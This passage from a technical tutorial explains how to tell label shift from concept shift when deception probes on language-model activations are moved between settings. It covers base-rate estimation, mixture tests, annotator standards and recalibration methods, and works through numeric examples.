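A slope below 1 can arise when one team uses a heavier penalty on large weights, which shrinks all of its probe's scores. The curve in the fourth row comes from careless labelling. If annotators get a random 10% of B's labels wrong, then p_B = 0.1 + 0.8·p_A. B's probabilities then stay between 0.1 and 0.9, so its scores flatten out at both ends but keep their order.

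The second level includes the first, since a constant difference gives a line with a slope of 1, and the third includes both, since a rising line is an increasing curve. The fourth covers pairs that fit none of these. Öhman and Koufakou treat the levels as reference points and do not sort every pair of classifiers into one of them. Real pairs fall in between, with an order that is mostly but not entirely the same.

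Two linear probes rarely fall at the third level. Both log-odds are linear functions of the activation. If one rises whenever the other does, over activations that vary in every direction, then the two weight vectors must be parallel, and plotting one log-odds against the other gives a straight line. A clear curve therefore suggests that the texts' activations vary in only a few directions, or that someone adjusted the probabilities after training.

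The levels describe how the probes' predictions are related but don't identify the cause. If two probes order texts differently, that does not prove they differ in meaning, because a different base rate in training can rotate the fitted direction. The relation also holds only for the texts compared, so two probes that agree up to a constant on customer-service chats may order political speeches quite differently.

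### Measurement invariance

Psychologists met the same difficulty with questionnaires. If people in one country score higher on an anxiety scale than people in another, they may be more anxious, or the translated questions may draw more "yes" answers from equally anxious people. The scale has measurement invariance if the second explanation is false. Pokropek and Pokropek (2021), in *Deep Neural Networks for Detecting Statistical Model Misspecifications*, give the formal version, which goes back to Mellenbergh (1989). With U for the response, θ for the trait and G for the group, it is

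P(U | θ, G) = P(U | θ).

Among people who are equally anxious, answers to an anxiety questionnaire should not depend on country. In a concept probe, the activation h takes the place of the answer, the concept y takes the place of the trait, and the population takes the place of the group, so the condition is that p(h | y) is the same in both populations. This is the condition for label shift, and it allows the populations to differ by any amount in how common the concept is.

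However, a probe depends on two instruments, the annotators who turn a text into a label and the language model that turns the text into an activation. Invariance can fail in either, and with the new chat format it fails only in the language model.

Psychometricians usually test invariance in steps. They model each answer as

answer = τ + λθ + noise,

where the loading λ is the effect of the trait on the answer, and the intercept τ sets the level of the answers. *Testing for intersectional measurement invariance with the alignment method* describes three successive levels. Configural invariance requires the same questions to measure the same traits in every group. Metric invariance adds equal loadings, and scalar invariance adds equal intercepts. When the answers are categories such as yes and no, researchers test the thresholds between categories instead of the intercepts, as *Scale length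 does matter* explains. For a yes/no label, the threshold is the point at which an annotator starts to say yes.

A question shows differential item functioning when equally anxious people from different groups answer it differently. According to *Measurement invariance of the kidney disease and quality of life instrument (KDQOL-SF)*, unequal intercepts make it uniform and unequal loadings make it non-uniform. Suppose 12% of people with low anxiety, 50% with average anxiety and 88% with high anxiety answer yes to the original question. If those percentages are 5%, 27% and 73% for a translation, the difference is uniform, because the log-odds of a yes are lower by 1 whatever the person's anxiety. This kind of difference is the first level of the ladder. If the percentages are instead 27%, 50% and 73%, the difference is non-uniform, because calm people answer yes more often than they did to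 the original and anxious people less often. The log-odds then rise with anxiety at half the original slope, which is the second level.

*Position* (2025) applies this framework to language models that fill in personality questionnaires written for people, and shows with a short example that invariance fails. A model's trait score therefore can't be interpreted the same way as a person's. The evidence comes from written answers, not from probes.

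Psychometricians set a stricter standard for slopes than the ladder does. The kidney-disease paper cites several theorists who hold that loadings must be equal before one can conclude that the trait has the same meaning in both groups. By that standard, a slope of 0.5 would count as a change in meaning, even though the probes rank all texts in the same order. The standard makes more sense for a scale with many questions, because if the loadings of only some questions fall, the total score weights the questions differently and can change how people rank. The coordinates of an activation are like the questions of a very long scale. The difference of class means keeps its direction if the concept's effect halves on every coordinate, but rotates if the effect halves on only some. For a probe that only has to rank texts, loadings that are equal up to a common factor are enough.

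Öhman and Koufakou mention the parallel with measurement invariance but did not run a formal test of it on their fine-tuned emotion classifiers.

### Stricter annotators

Suppose two groups of annotators label the same texts, and one group demands stronger evidence before it calls a text deceptive. González and colleagues count this as concept shift, because moving the cut-off changes what counts as positive. In their own data, they label Amazon reviews positive or negative by choosing a cut-off in the star ratings. The share of book reviews labelled positive falls from 84% to 58% when the cut-off rises from three stars to five, although the reviews and the opinions in them stay the same.

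Under the logistic curve from the earlier example about fear, stricter annotators lower the log-odds of a positive label by a constant amount. Take three equally common kinds of text: innocent, doubtful and blatant. The lenient group calls 2%, 50% and 98% of them deceptive, which correspond to log-odds of −4, 0 and 4. The strict group's log-odds are 2 lower for each kind, so it calls 0.2%, 12% and 88% deceptive. If the kind of text can be determined from the activation, probes trained on the two sets of labels will differ by 2 in log-odds on every text.

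This case is not label shift, because the make-up of the positives differs between the groups. Doubtful texts are a third of the lenient group's positives and 12% of the strict group's. Under label shift, an offset of −2 would turn a base rate of 50% into 12%, but the strict group's actual share of positive labels is 33%. The offset is three times as large as the labels' base rates can explain, and the base rate of deception itself has not changed.

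Whether the meaning has changed depends on what the concept is for. If "deceptive" is a yes/no category, the cut-off is part of its meaning, so the two groups, with their different cut-offs, mean different things. If deceptiveness is a matter of degree, both groups use the same scale but divide it at different points. A team can ignore the difference if it uses a probe to pick the hundred most suspicious conversations for review, but not if it reports what share of conversations is deceptive, because that share depends on the cut-off.

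### A different mix of deceptions

In the next case, the annotators agree about every text, but the mix of deceptive texts differs between two collections. Suppose each collection contains 900 honest texts and 100 deceptive ones. The first has 90 outright lies and 10 evasions, and the second has 10 lies and 90 evasions. In both collections, 80% of lies produce an activation typical of false statements, 80% of evasions produce one typical of a change of subject, and the other lies and evasions produce one typical of plain answers. Honest texts produce the false-statement pattern 5% of the time, the change-of-subject pattern 5% of the time, and the plain-answer pattern 90% of the time.

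| Activation typical of | First collection: deceptive, honest | Probability of deception | Second collection: deceptive, honest | Probability of deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False statement | 72, 45 | 0.62 | 8, 45 | 0.15 |
| Change of subject | 8, 45 | 0.15 | 72, 45 | 0.62 |
| Plain answer | 20, 810 | 0.02 | 20, 810 | 0.02 |

A perfect probe for the first collection ranks false statements above changes of subject, and a perfect probe for the second does the reverse. No increasing function maps one probe's scores to the other's, so this is ordering divergence. Both p(h | y) and p(y | h) differ between the collections, even though the base rate is 10% in both and the rule f labels each lie and each evasion the same way in either.

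González and colleagues call such cases local covariate shift. They give the example of ecologists who estimate amounts of plankton from photographs and group the species into a few broad classes. When a class becomes more common, often only one species in it has multiplied. González and colleagues assume that p(y | h) stays about the same, and note that an abrupt change can break this assumption. The assumption fails in the table because some honest texts look like lies or evasions. The researchers also point out that the shift would be plain label shift if each species had its own label. A team with separate labels for lies and evasions would find that only their proportions had changed, and could correct for that.

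A changed mix can also look like a constant offset if the comparison is too narrow. Suppose the two teams compare their probes only on texts with the false-statement pattern. However strong the pattern is, the odds of deception are nine times lower in the second collection, so the log-odds differ by a constant 2.2. If the teams took this for label shift, they would conclude that deception had fallen from 10% of texts to 1.2%, when it had not fallen at all.

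### When rarity widens the category

The last case is the most awkward because the base rate itself changes the meaning. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed students 1,000 dots, one at a time, in colours from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each dot was blue. Half of the first 200 dots came from the blue end of the range. For some students, this share then fell in steps to 6%. By the end, these students were calling dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. Students for whom the share stayed at 50% did not change their judgments.

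The effect appeared even when the experimenters announced that blue dots would become rarer, when they told students to answer consistently, and when they promised $10 to each of the five most consistent. It also appeared when the share of blue dots fell abruptly, and it reversed when blue dots became more common. Students showed the same effect when they judged whether 800 computer-generated faces were threatening. In the experiment closest to text annotation, students accepted or rejected 240 proposals for scientific studies, as an ethics board would. As clearly unethical proposals became rare, the students rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

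The shift mostly affects borderline cases, as adding a constant to the log-odds would, because clear cases already have probabilities near 0 or 1. But in the model that Levari and colleagues fitted to the dots, the change in log-odds wasn't exactly constant, since it also depended on the dot's colour.

Rarity can narrow a category as well as widen it. In a simulated airport screening task, people missed more weapons as weapons became rarer, which suggests a narrower category. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, traced these opposite effects to feedback. They cut the share of blue dots from 50% to 10% and told some people, but not others, whether each answer was right. People widened "blue" without feedback and narrowed it with feedback. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice themselves saying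 yes less often and compensate, while people with feedback notice their false alarms and become more cautious. In both conditions, the cut-off for "blue" moved, but people's ability to tell bluer dots from more purple ones barely changed.

The widening is the less reliable of the two effects. Lyu and colleagues repeated the experiment with rounded and bumpy shapes, and the category did not widen among people who had first done the task with feedback. In a large online study of skin lesions, *How one block of trials influences the next*, people given feedback became more cautious when the category was rare, and stayed so in the next block. Without feedback, the category widened slightly, but the change could have been due to chance.

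A change in base rate may affect more than the cut-off. *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation*, a conference abstract from 2025, describes an experiment in which people rated how similar colours were, without sorting them into categories. Their ratings changed when 90% of the colours came from one category. If similarity depends on frequency, a change in base rate might also alter the order in which annotators would rank borderline texts.

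Albrecht and Spektor's *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* discusses range-frequency theory as a possible explanation for the effect. According to this theory, people judge an item partly by its position between the extremes they have seen and partly by its rank among recent items. When most dots are purple, a mixed shade ranks among the bluest and seems blue. Albrecht and Spektor support this explanation with a follow-up by Levari (2022), in which the effect shrank or disappeared when the rare category's range grew as the category became rarer. They also cite studies in which the effect appeared in judgments of women's body size but not men's, as evidence against a universal mechanism.

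Albrecht and Spektor also trained a small recurrent neural network on a stream of inputs in which one category became rare. The network shifted in the opposite direction from people who received no feedback. On an unbalanced test set, it recognised all members of the common category but only 61% of the rare one. A classifier that minimises errors should do this, since a lower base rate lowers the log-odds that any ambiguous input belongs to the category. A probe trained on people's labels could therefore show both effects, which would partly cancel.

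A shift in the annotators' standard would distort a correction for the base rate, as an invented example shows. Suppose annotators read 1,000 conversations, of which 300 are clear lies, 200 are borderline and 500 are honest. They label all the clear lies and a quarter of the borderline cases as deceptive, 350 in total. A later batch of 1,000 has only 50 clear lies and 200 borderline cases. By the old standard, 100 of these conversations would be deceptive, but the annotators now label 60% of the borderline cases as deceptive, which brings the total to 170. The log-odds of the base rate appear to have fallen by 0.97, when by the old standard they fell by 1.58.

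None of these experiments involved labelling text for a probe, so we don't know how often this happens in practice. Annotators who read one text after another without feedback work in conditions much like those of the dot experiment. If a platform regularly scores annotators against known answers, they do get feedback and might narrow the category instead.

### From a constant offset to a base-rate difference

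Suppose an analyst finds a constant offset between two deception probes and concludes that deception was more common in one training collection than in the other, by the amount that the offset implies. The full argument needs five premises:

1. On the texts compared, the log-odds of the two probes differ by the same amount.
2. Each probe gives the true log-odds of a positive label in its own training population.
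3. Both groups of annotators started with the same standard.
4. Neither group changed its standard in response to how many positives it saw.
5. Deceptive texts have the same distribution of activations in both populations, and so do honest texts.

Stricter annotators break premise 3. The conclusion is then false, because deception was equally common in both collections. Prevalence-induced concept change breaks premise 4. The base rates do differ, but not by the amount the offset implies. A changed mix of subtypes breaks premise 5, and usually premise 1 as well, unless the comparison covers only one kind of text. Premise 2 fails for a probe built from the difference of class means, because its intercept is arbitrary until someone calibrates it, so an offset between two such probes is no evidence about base rates.

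Premises 2 to 5 together imply that the offset between the probes is constant, so the observation in premise 1 tests them but does not prove them. If the offset varies from text to text by more than noise, at least one of premises 2 to 5 is false. If it is constant, they could all be true, or one could be false in a way that happens to leave the offset unchanged across texts.

Tasche discusses the general condition under which the gap is constant, known as factorizable joint shift. The frequency of every combination of activation and label changes by a factor that splits into two parts:

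q(h, y) / p(h, y) = u(h) · v(y).

Dividing the factor for y = 1 by the factor for y = 0 cancels u(h), so the log-odds of every text change by the same amount, log [v(1)/v(0)]. Conversely, if the true log-odds of every text change by the same amount, the factor must be a product of the form u(h)v(y). Under label shift, u is constant, and under covariate shift, v is constant. A mixture of the two shifts also changes the log-odds by a constant, but the size of that constant does not match the change in base rate.

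For example, suppose half of all texts look suspicious and half look innocent, and that 80% of the suspicious ones and 20% of the innocent ones are deceptive. The base rate of deception is then 50%. In a second population, the log-odds of deception are lower by 1.39 for both kinds of text, so 50% of suspicious texts and 6% of innocent ones are deceptive. Under label shift, 32% of the texts in the second population would look suspicious and the base rate would be 20%. But if the second population came from a source where 80% of texts look suspicious, its base rate would be 41%. In both cases the offset is 1.39 and every annotator applies the same standard.

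## Whether data can tell the two kinds of disagreement apart

Suppose a team trains a deception probe on labelled texts from one platform, the source, and then runs it on texts from another, the target. The probe flags 45% of the source texts but only 17% of the target texts. Either deception is rarer on the target platform, or the probe's scores relate to deception differently there. How much the team can find out depends on whether it has only the target texts, labels for some of them, or a second probe to run on the same texts.

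### Estimating a base rate without labels

Black-box shift estimation, which Lipton and colleagues proposed, needs only the flags. The team first measures the probe's true and false positive rates on labelled source texts that it kept out of training. Suppose they are 0.8 and 0.1. Under label shift, both rates are the same on the target, so if π is the target's base rate,

flag rate = 0.8π + 0.1(1 − π).

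A flag rate of 17% then gives π = (0.17 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.10. In every 100 target texts, the probe correctly flags 8 of the 10 deceptive ones and wrongly flags 9 of the 90 honest ones.

With more than two classes, a confusion matrix replaces the two rates. It records how often the classifier predicts each class for members of each true class. Lipton and colleagues prove that the estimate converges to the true base rates under three assumptions: label shift holds, every class in the target also appears in the source, and the matrix is invertible. For a yes/no probe, the last condition means that the true and false positive rates differ, so a probe can meet it even if it is inaccurate or badly calibrated.

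A weak probe gives a noisier estimate, because the formula divides by the difference between the true and false positive rates. With 1,000 target texts, the estimate of 10% has a standard error of 1.7 percentage points. If the true positive rate were 0.3 instead of 0.8, the standard error would be 5.1 points. Errors in the measured rates add noise too. If the team measured the stronger probe's rates on 100 deceptive and 100 honest source texts, these errors alone would cause a standard error of 3.9 points, however many target texts the team collected. *Quantification Under Prior Probability Shift* (Vaz, Izbicki and Stern, 2018) proves that, in the worst case, no method's squared error can shrink faster than one over the size of the smaller sample, whether that is the labelled source or the unlabelled target.

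The method fails if the false positive rate doesn't stay at 0.1. Suppose honest texts on the new platform are harder to classify, and the probe flags 17% of them. The flag rate would then be 17% with no deceptive texts at all, and the formula would still give a base rate of 10%. Many other combinations fit equally well:

| Base rate in the target | True positive rate | False positive rate | Flag rate |
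|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | any | 0.17 | 17% |
| 5% | 0.80 | 0.137 | 17% |
| 10% | 0.80 | 0.10 | 17% |
| 17.5% | 0.50 | 0.10 | 17% |

Lipton and colleagues also use their method to test for a changed base rate, by checking whether the probe's outputs are distributed differently on the two platforms. This test assumes label shift. A drop from 45% to 17% shows that something has changed, but we can conclude that it was the base rate only if that assumption holds.

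### Expectation-maximisation

Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker published another method in 2002, which uses the probe's probabilities instead of its flags. It is an expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, meaning that it alternates between guessing the unknown labels and re-estimating the base rate from those guesses:

1. Take the source base rate as the first guess for the target.
2. Correct the probability of every target text for the current guess, by adding the difference between the log-odds of the two base rates to the text's log-odds.
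3. Average the corrected probabilities. This average is the new guess.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the guess stops changing.

In the example, half of the source texts were deceptive. The deceptive share was 0.8/(0.8 + 0.1) = 89% among source texts the probe flagged and 0.2/(0.2 + 0.9) = 18% among the rest. Suppose the probe outputs only these two probabilities, 0.89 and 0.18. It gives the higher one to 17% of target texts, so its average output on the target is 30%, which becomes the first estimate of the target's base rate. Correcting for a base rate of 30% lowers the two probabilities to 0.78 and 0.09, and their average over the target texts to 20%. Repeating the correction gives 16%, 14% and 12%, and the estimate eventually settles at 10%, the same as the black-box estimate.

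*A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (Garg, Wu and colleagues, 2020) explains why this method needs a calibrated probe. The algorithm searches for the base rate that makes the target data most likely, and it computes this likelihood as if the probe's probabilities were correct for the source data. If an overconfident probe gave 0.99 and 0.05 to the same two groups of texts, the algorithm would estimate a base rate of 17%, because it would treat almost every flag as correct.

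Garg and colleagues prove that under label shift, calibration on the source and an invertible confusion matrix are enough for the estimate to converge to the true value. They also show that black-box estimation is roughly the same method with a very coarse calibration that keeps only the flag, not the full score. In their experiments on synthetic data and images, a finer calibration made the squared error two to ten times lower, depending on the size of the shift.

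A team can check calibration with its source labels, but a calibrated probe still gives the wrong base rate if the label shift assumption is false. EM correction made transfer slightly worse for Öhman and Koufakou's fine-tuned emotion classifiers, even after calibration on the source data.

### Why unlabelled texts are not enough

Under covariate shift, the probability of deception is still 0.89 for flagged texts and 0.18 for the others, and only the share of flagged texts has changed. The algorithm's first average, 30%, is then the correct base rate, and the team should stop there. If label shift holds instead, the team should continue to 10%. The team can't tell from the unlabelled texts which kind of shift has occurred.

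Tasche makes the general point that data alone cannot separate label shift from covariate shift, because two target populations with the same distribution of activations look identical until someone labels them. This holds even if the team knows the exact joint distribution of activations and labels in the source and the exact distribution of activations in the target, and even if every combination of activation and label in the target also occurs in the source.

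Unlabelled texts can sometimes refute the label shift assumption, however, because it is compatible with only some distributions of target activations. They can't confirm it. They can never refute covariate shift, which is compatible with any distribution of target activations that the source covers.

Assuming that every text's log-odds have moved by the same constant doesn't help tell the two kinds of disagreement apart. Tasche shows that, for a yes/no concept, every target base rate strictly between 0 and 1 fits the unlabelled data with a suitable constant. In the example, a constant of −2.2 implies a base rate of 10%, a constant of 0 implies 30%, and a constant of +1.1 implies 50%.

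Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, show a practical consequence of this ignorance. A prediction set lists every label that is still plausible for an input, and they require it to contain the true label with a fixed probability in each class. They construct two target populations with identical inputs, but one group of inputs belongs to a certain class only in the first population. Without target labels, a rule that meets the requirement in both populations has to list that class for the whole group, which is unnecessary in the second. Similarly, suppose a deception probe must catch 90% of deceptive texts, and a large group of low-scoring role-play texts could be either deceptive or harmless. The threshold would have to be low enough to flag them, and if they are harmless, all those flags are false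 alarms.

### The mixture test

Vaz and colleagues use the whole distribution of scores to test label shift. Label shift leaves the distribution of scores within each class unchanged, so the distribution of target scores must be a mixture of the two source distributions,

F_target = p·F_deceptive + (1 − p)·F_honest,

for some p between 0 and 1. The test finds the p that brings the mixture closest to the observed scores and measures the remaining distance. It then simulates many datasets in which label shift is true, to see how often chance alone produces a distance that large.

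A single flag rate gives this test little to work with, since some p fits any flag rate between 10% and 80%. Splitting the flagged texts by score makes it stricter, as these invented figures show:

| | Not flagged | Just above the threshold | Far above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive texts, source | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Honest texts, source | 90% | 8% | 2% |
| Target X | 83% | 10.2% | 6.8% |
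| Target Y | 83% | 15% | 2% |

The probe flags 17% of texts in both targets. Target X is exactly a mixture with p = 0.10, so it passes the test. Target Y is not a mixture for any p. Only 2% of its texts score far above the threshold, which requires p = 0, but at p = 0 only 8% should score just above the threshold, and 15% of Y's texts do. With enough texts, the test rejects label shift for Y.

Passing the test proves much less. Target X may contain 10% deceptive texts, or it may contain only honest texts whose scores happen to fall in these proportions. Vaz and colleagues give a more extreme counterexample. Suppose that deceptive and honest texts in the target both have the score distribution that deceptive texts had in the source, perhaps because a new chat format raises the score of every honest text. The mixture then fits perfectly with p = 1, so the target passes the test with an estimated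 base rate of 100%, whatever the true rate is.

In one of their simulations of this problem, source scores were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, around 0 for negatives and 2 for positives, and only the target negatives moved. The test generally had high power to detect such a move. But if the negatives move to exactly 2, where the positives are, the target is again a perfect mixture and the test cannot detect the move.

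Rejection rules out label shift for the scores, and with it any base-rate estimate that assumes label shift. But it doesn't show that the meaning of deception has changed, because a new chat format, a different mix of lies and evasions, or covariate shift alone can lead to rejection. The test also uses only the scores, so it can miss changes in the activations along directions that don't affect the frozen probe's scores. Those changes could still give a newly trained probe a different direction.

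### Sparse joint shift

Sparse joint shift is a weaker assumption than label shift, but it still lets a team estimate base rates without target labels. It allows the label and a few features to change together in any way, as long as the remaining features keep their distribution given the label and those few features. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2022) introduced it in *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* with the example of a company that predicts which customers will leave. Over two years, the share who leave rises in some states and falls in others, but within each state, those who leave look the same as before, and so do those who stay.

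For a probe, the changing feature could be the type of conversation. Suppose the probe flags 5% of honest customer-service chats, 30% of honest role-play and 80% of deceptive texts of either type. In the source, role-play made up 20% of the honest texts, so the overall false positive rate was 10%. If the target contains no deception but is 48% role-play, the probe flags 0.52 × 5% + 0.48 × 30% = 17% of it. Applying the black-box formula to all texts together would give a base rate of 10%. Applying it to each type separately gives the correct base rate of 0% for both.

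Tasche points out that this calculation also tests whether label shift holds. If it does, the estimates for the separate groups must combine to give the estimate for all texts, whichever groups the team chooses. If the gap between 10% and 0% is too large to be sampling error, label shift does not hold.

Chen and colleagues prove that unlabelled data determine the target under this assumption if the remaining features still separate the classes well enough within each group. This condition fails if more than half of the features may shift. A new domain could easily change a large share of an activation's thousands of coordinates, so a known attribute such as the type of conversation is probably a better choice than individual coordinates. Tasche considers finding suitable groups an open problem when background knowledge doesn't suggest any. *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) narrows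 the assumption to changes in how common the label is within each group. In its example, a disease becomes more or less common at a given age, while its symptoms at that age stay the same.

### What a few labels add

Even a small number of target labels can separate explanations that unlabelled texts cannot. Suppose the team labels 50 randomly chosen texts from the 17% that the probe flagged. It should find about 24 deceptive texts if label shift holds, about 44 if covariate shift holds, and none if only the false positive rate has risen. Sampling error is unlikely to obscure differences this large.

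Labels for a random sample of all target texts also give a direct estimate of the base rate, with no assumption about the shift. With 50 labels and a base rate of 10%, its standard error is 4.2 points. Vaz and colleagues combine this estimate with the one from unlabelled texts, giving more weight to whichever has the smaller expected error. If the unlabelled estimate has a standard error of 3.9 points, as above, the combined estimate has a standard error of 2.9 points. The team should first check that label shift holds, because if it doesn't, the unlabelled estimate could bias the combined one.

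Setting reliable thresholds takes more labels. A team using Han and colleagues' method needs at least 42 labelled texts of each class to be 95% confident that its thresholds cover 90% of both classes. If 1% of texts are deceptive, the team would have to label about 4,200 random texts to find 42 deceptive ones. Beyond this minimum, halving the error in the thresholds takes about four times as many labels.

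A method can use labels without testing its assumption about the shift. In *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions*, Tenzer, Tolochinsky and Romano (2026) combine a few labelled examples with many unlabelled ones to detect a departure from a reference distribution. They use the same statistic whether p(h | y) or p(h) is assumed to be fixed. A user who assumes that p(h | y) is fixed must interpret the departure as a change in the base rate, while one who assumes that p(h) is fixed must interpret it as a change in p(y | h).

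### Splitting the evidence

Vovk (2020), in *Testing for concept shift online*, uses labelled examples in the order they arrived to separate the two kinds of change. The method works like a gambler who starts with a capital of 1 and bets against the hypothesis that nothing is changing. If the hypothesis is true, the bets are fair, so the chance of ever reaching a capital of 1,000 is at most one in 1,000. A large capital is therefore evidence of change.

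To detect concept shift, by which Vovk means a change in p(h | y), the method ranks each new example by how unusual it is among the examples so far with the same label. If each class looks the same throughout, these ranks are evenly spread, no matter how often each class occurs. The gambler can expect to profit only if some class starts to look different. To detect label shift, a second gambler uses a score that depends only on an example's label. Vovk proves that multiplying the two gamblers' capital gives a valid measure of the evidence for either kind of change.

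Vovk tried this on 9,298 images of handwritten digits. The capital for concept shift reached about 10¹⁰, and it began climbing to that value only in the last 2,007 images, which had originally been a separate test set. The capital for label shift exceeded 10¹⁸. When Vovk measured unusualness another way, the evidence for concept shift grew and the evidence for label shift shrank. The two numbers depend on the measure, so we can't treat them as each shift's share of the total change.

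Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, measure how much each kind of change contributes to a drop in performance. They need labelled examples from both populations. They also need inputs that occur in both, because only for those can they compare how labels relate to inputs. Their method defines a shared distribution, which gives the most weight to inputs that are common in both populations, and then goes from source to target in three steps:

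1. Replace the source inputs with the shared inputs.
2. On the shared inputs, replace the source's relation between inputs and labels with the target's.
3. Replace the shared inputs with the target inputs.

The change in average error at each step is that step's contribution, and the three contributions add up to the total drop.

In one test, a model trained on census data from West Virginia predicted who was employed with 70% accuracy there but only 61% in Maryland. The method attributed a substantial part of the drop to the second step. Cai and colleagues had created this shift deliberately by leaving education out of the inputs. When they added education, accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%. Since "employed" meant the same in both states, a large second step can come from missing information rather than a change in meaning.

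If the inputs are activations, a change in base rate can also appear in the second step, because it changes p(y | h). To study label shift, it is better to use the label in place of the inputs, which the method allows. Suppose half of the source texts and 10% of the target texts are deceptive. The probe misses 20% of deceptive texts in both, but it flags 10% of honest texts in the source and 20% in the target. Its overall error rate rises from 15% to 20%. Under the formula Cai and colleagues use, 21% of the texts in the shared distribution are deceptive. The overall error rate on that distribution is 12.1% with the source's error rates for each class and 20% with the target's. The lower base rate therefore reduced the error by 2.9 percentage points, while the change within the honest class added 7.9.

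These methods take the labels as given, so a difference in how strict the annotators are can be mistaken for a difference in the texts. To rule this out, the same annotators should label texts from both platforms, or both groups of annotators should label the same texts.

### Running both probes on the same texts

If the second platform has its own probe, the team can run both probes on the same texts and check whether their scores differ by a constant or put the texts in a different order. This check requires no labels.

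Some difference in order is noise from training, so the comparison needs a baseline. Öhman and Koufakou trained their emotion classifiers three times with different random seeds. After fitting the best increasing curve between two same-named outputs, they compared the remaining gap with the gap between reruns of a single output. On average, the gap between same-named outputs was only 1.2 times as large as the gap between reruns. For the two "surprise" outputs with a rank correlation of 0.33, it was about three times as large, which is hard to explain as noise. But they caution that such a comparison can't show whether the cause is the annotation guidelines, the meaning of the label or the kind of text in the training data.

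If the team can label only a few texts, those on which the probes disagree most are a good choice. Öhman and Koufakou looked at 103 texts that one "surprise" output ranked in its top quarter and the other in its bottom quarter. The annotators of the first output's dataset had labelled 64% of them as surprise. Of the 28 texts with the opposite ranking, they had labelled only one as surprise. Those annotators therefore saw a clear difference between the two groups of texts, though the other dataset's annotators might have judged them differently.

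| Data | What a team can establish | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of unlabelled target texts | That label shift is false, if the scores don't form a mixture | The base rate, unless the team assumes a type of shift |
| A few labels from the target | The base rate under those labels, and large changes in the true and false positive rates | Whether the texts or the annotators' standard changed |
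| The same texts scored by both probes | Whether the probes differ by a constant or in their order, on those texts | Why they differ, and which probe is right |
| The same texts labelled by both groups of annotators | Whether the two groups apply the label differently to those texts | Whether the language model represents the two platforms' texts differently |

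## Recalibrating a probe for a new setting

A team that moves a deception probe to a new platform can repair it in several ways, from adding a constant to every score to training a new direction. Repairs with more free parameters can remove more kinds of disagreement but need more labels from the new platform.

### Five repairs, from least to most freedom

In the table, ℓ is the log-odds from the old probe, and π and π′ are the old and new base rates. The label counts are rules of thumb.

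| Repair | New score | It works if | Labels from the new setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift by known base rates | ℓ + c, with c = log [π′/(1−π′)] − log [π/(1−π)] | Label shift holds and the probe was calibrated before | None, if the team knows both base rates |
| Fit an intercept | ℓ + c, with c fitted to the labels | All log-odds are off by the same amount | About 25 of the rarer class |
| Platt scaling | a·ℓ + c, with a and c fitted | The correct log-odds are a straight-line function of the old ones | One hundred to a few hundred |
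| Isotonic regression | g(ℓ), with g any increasing function | The probe ranks the texts correctly | About a thousand |
| Retrain the direction | w′·h + b′ | A linear probe can read the concept from the activations | Several hundred to several thousand |

The first repair removes only a difference in base rates. A fitted intercept removes any constant offset, including one that comes from stricter annotators, so its success doesn't show that the base rate changed. The best-fitting intercept, c, makes the average predicted probability equal to the share of positives among the labelled texts. If positives are rare, the standard error of c is at least about one over the square root of the number of positives, so 25 positives give a standard error of about 0.2 or more on the log-odds scale.

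Platt scaling, which John Platt proposed in 1999 for support vector machines, also corrects the spread of the scores. A slope a below 1 reduces the spread, which corrects overconfidence in a probe. Temperature scaling is similar but fits only the slope, leaving the intercept c at zero.

Isotonic regression allows any increasing curve, so it can also undo the flattening that random label errors cause. It sorts the texts from lowest to highest score and starts with each text's label, 0 or 1, as its probability. Wherever a text has a higher value than the next one, the method merges the two and assigns them their average, repeating this until the values never fall. The resulting curve is a staircase, and with few labels its steps reflect noise. For example, if the five highest-scoring texts all happen to be deceptive, the method gives them a probability of exactly 1.

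None of these four repairs can reverse the order of two texts, so although they could make probe B match probe A, they could not do the same for probe C. Only retraining can change the order, and it has to estimate thousands of weights instead of one or two numbers. A penalty on large weights makes this possible with several hundred texts. A team can also penalise the distance from the old weights, so that the direction moves only as far as the new labels support.

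### How much each repair can improve the Brier score

The miscalibration and discrimination in a Brier score respond to different repairs. To calculate them, we group texts by their predicted probability. Group k contains a share f of all texts, the probe gives them probability p, and a share o of them is positive. With ō for the overall base rate,

Brier score = Σ f(p − o)² − Σ f(o − ō)² + ō(1 − ō).

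The first sum is miscalibration. The second is discrimination, which is large if the share of positives differs a lot between groups. The last term is the score of the constant guess. If every text has its own probability, the steps of the isotonic staircase can serve as the groups for measuring discrimination.

Suppose a probe was calibrated on a platform where half the texts were deceptive. On a new platform, it sorts texts into four equal-sized groups, in which 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the texts are deceptive, so the base rate is about 21%.

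| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 | Miscalibration | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed share | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.50 | | |
| No repair | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.129 | 0.266 |
| Known base rates, c = −1.31 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.42 | 0.84 | 0.042 | 0.179 |
| Fitted intercept, c = −2.47 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.63 | 0.006 | 0.143 |
| Platt scaling, a = 0.53, c = −1.68 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.001 | 0.137 |
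| Isotonic regression | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.137 |

After the base-rate correction, the probe still scores worse than always predicting 21%, which would score 0.167. Platt scaling removes nearly all of the miscalibration, leaving almost nothing for isotonic regression to improve. Discrimination is 0.030 in every row, and only a new direction could raise it.

The table shows results for unlimited labels. With 100 labelled texts, the standard errors in Platt scaling would be 0.15 for the slope of 0.53 and 0.33 for the intercept. A team should compare the repairs on labels it did not use for fitting, because isotonic regression always has the lowest Brier score on the fitting data among the four repairs that keep the old direction.

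### Calibration transfer in spectroscopy

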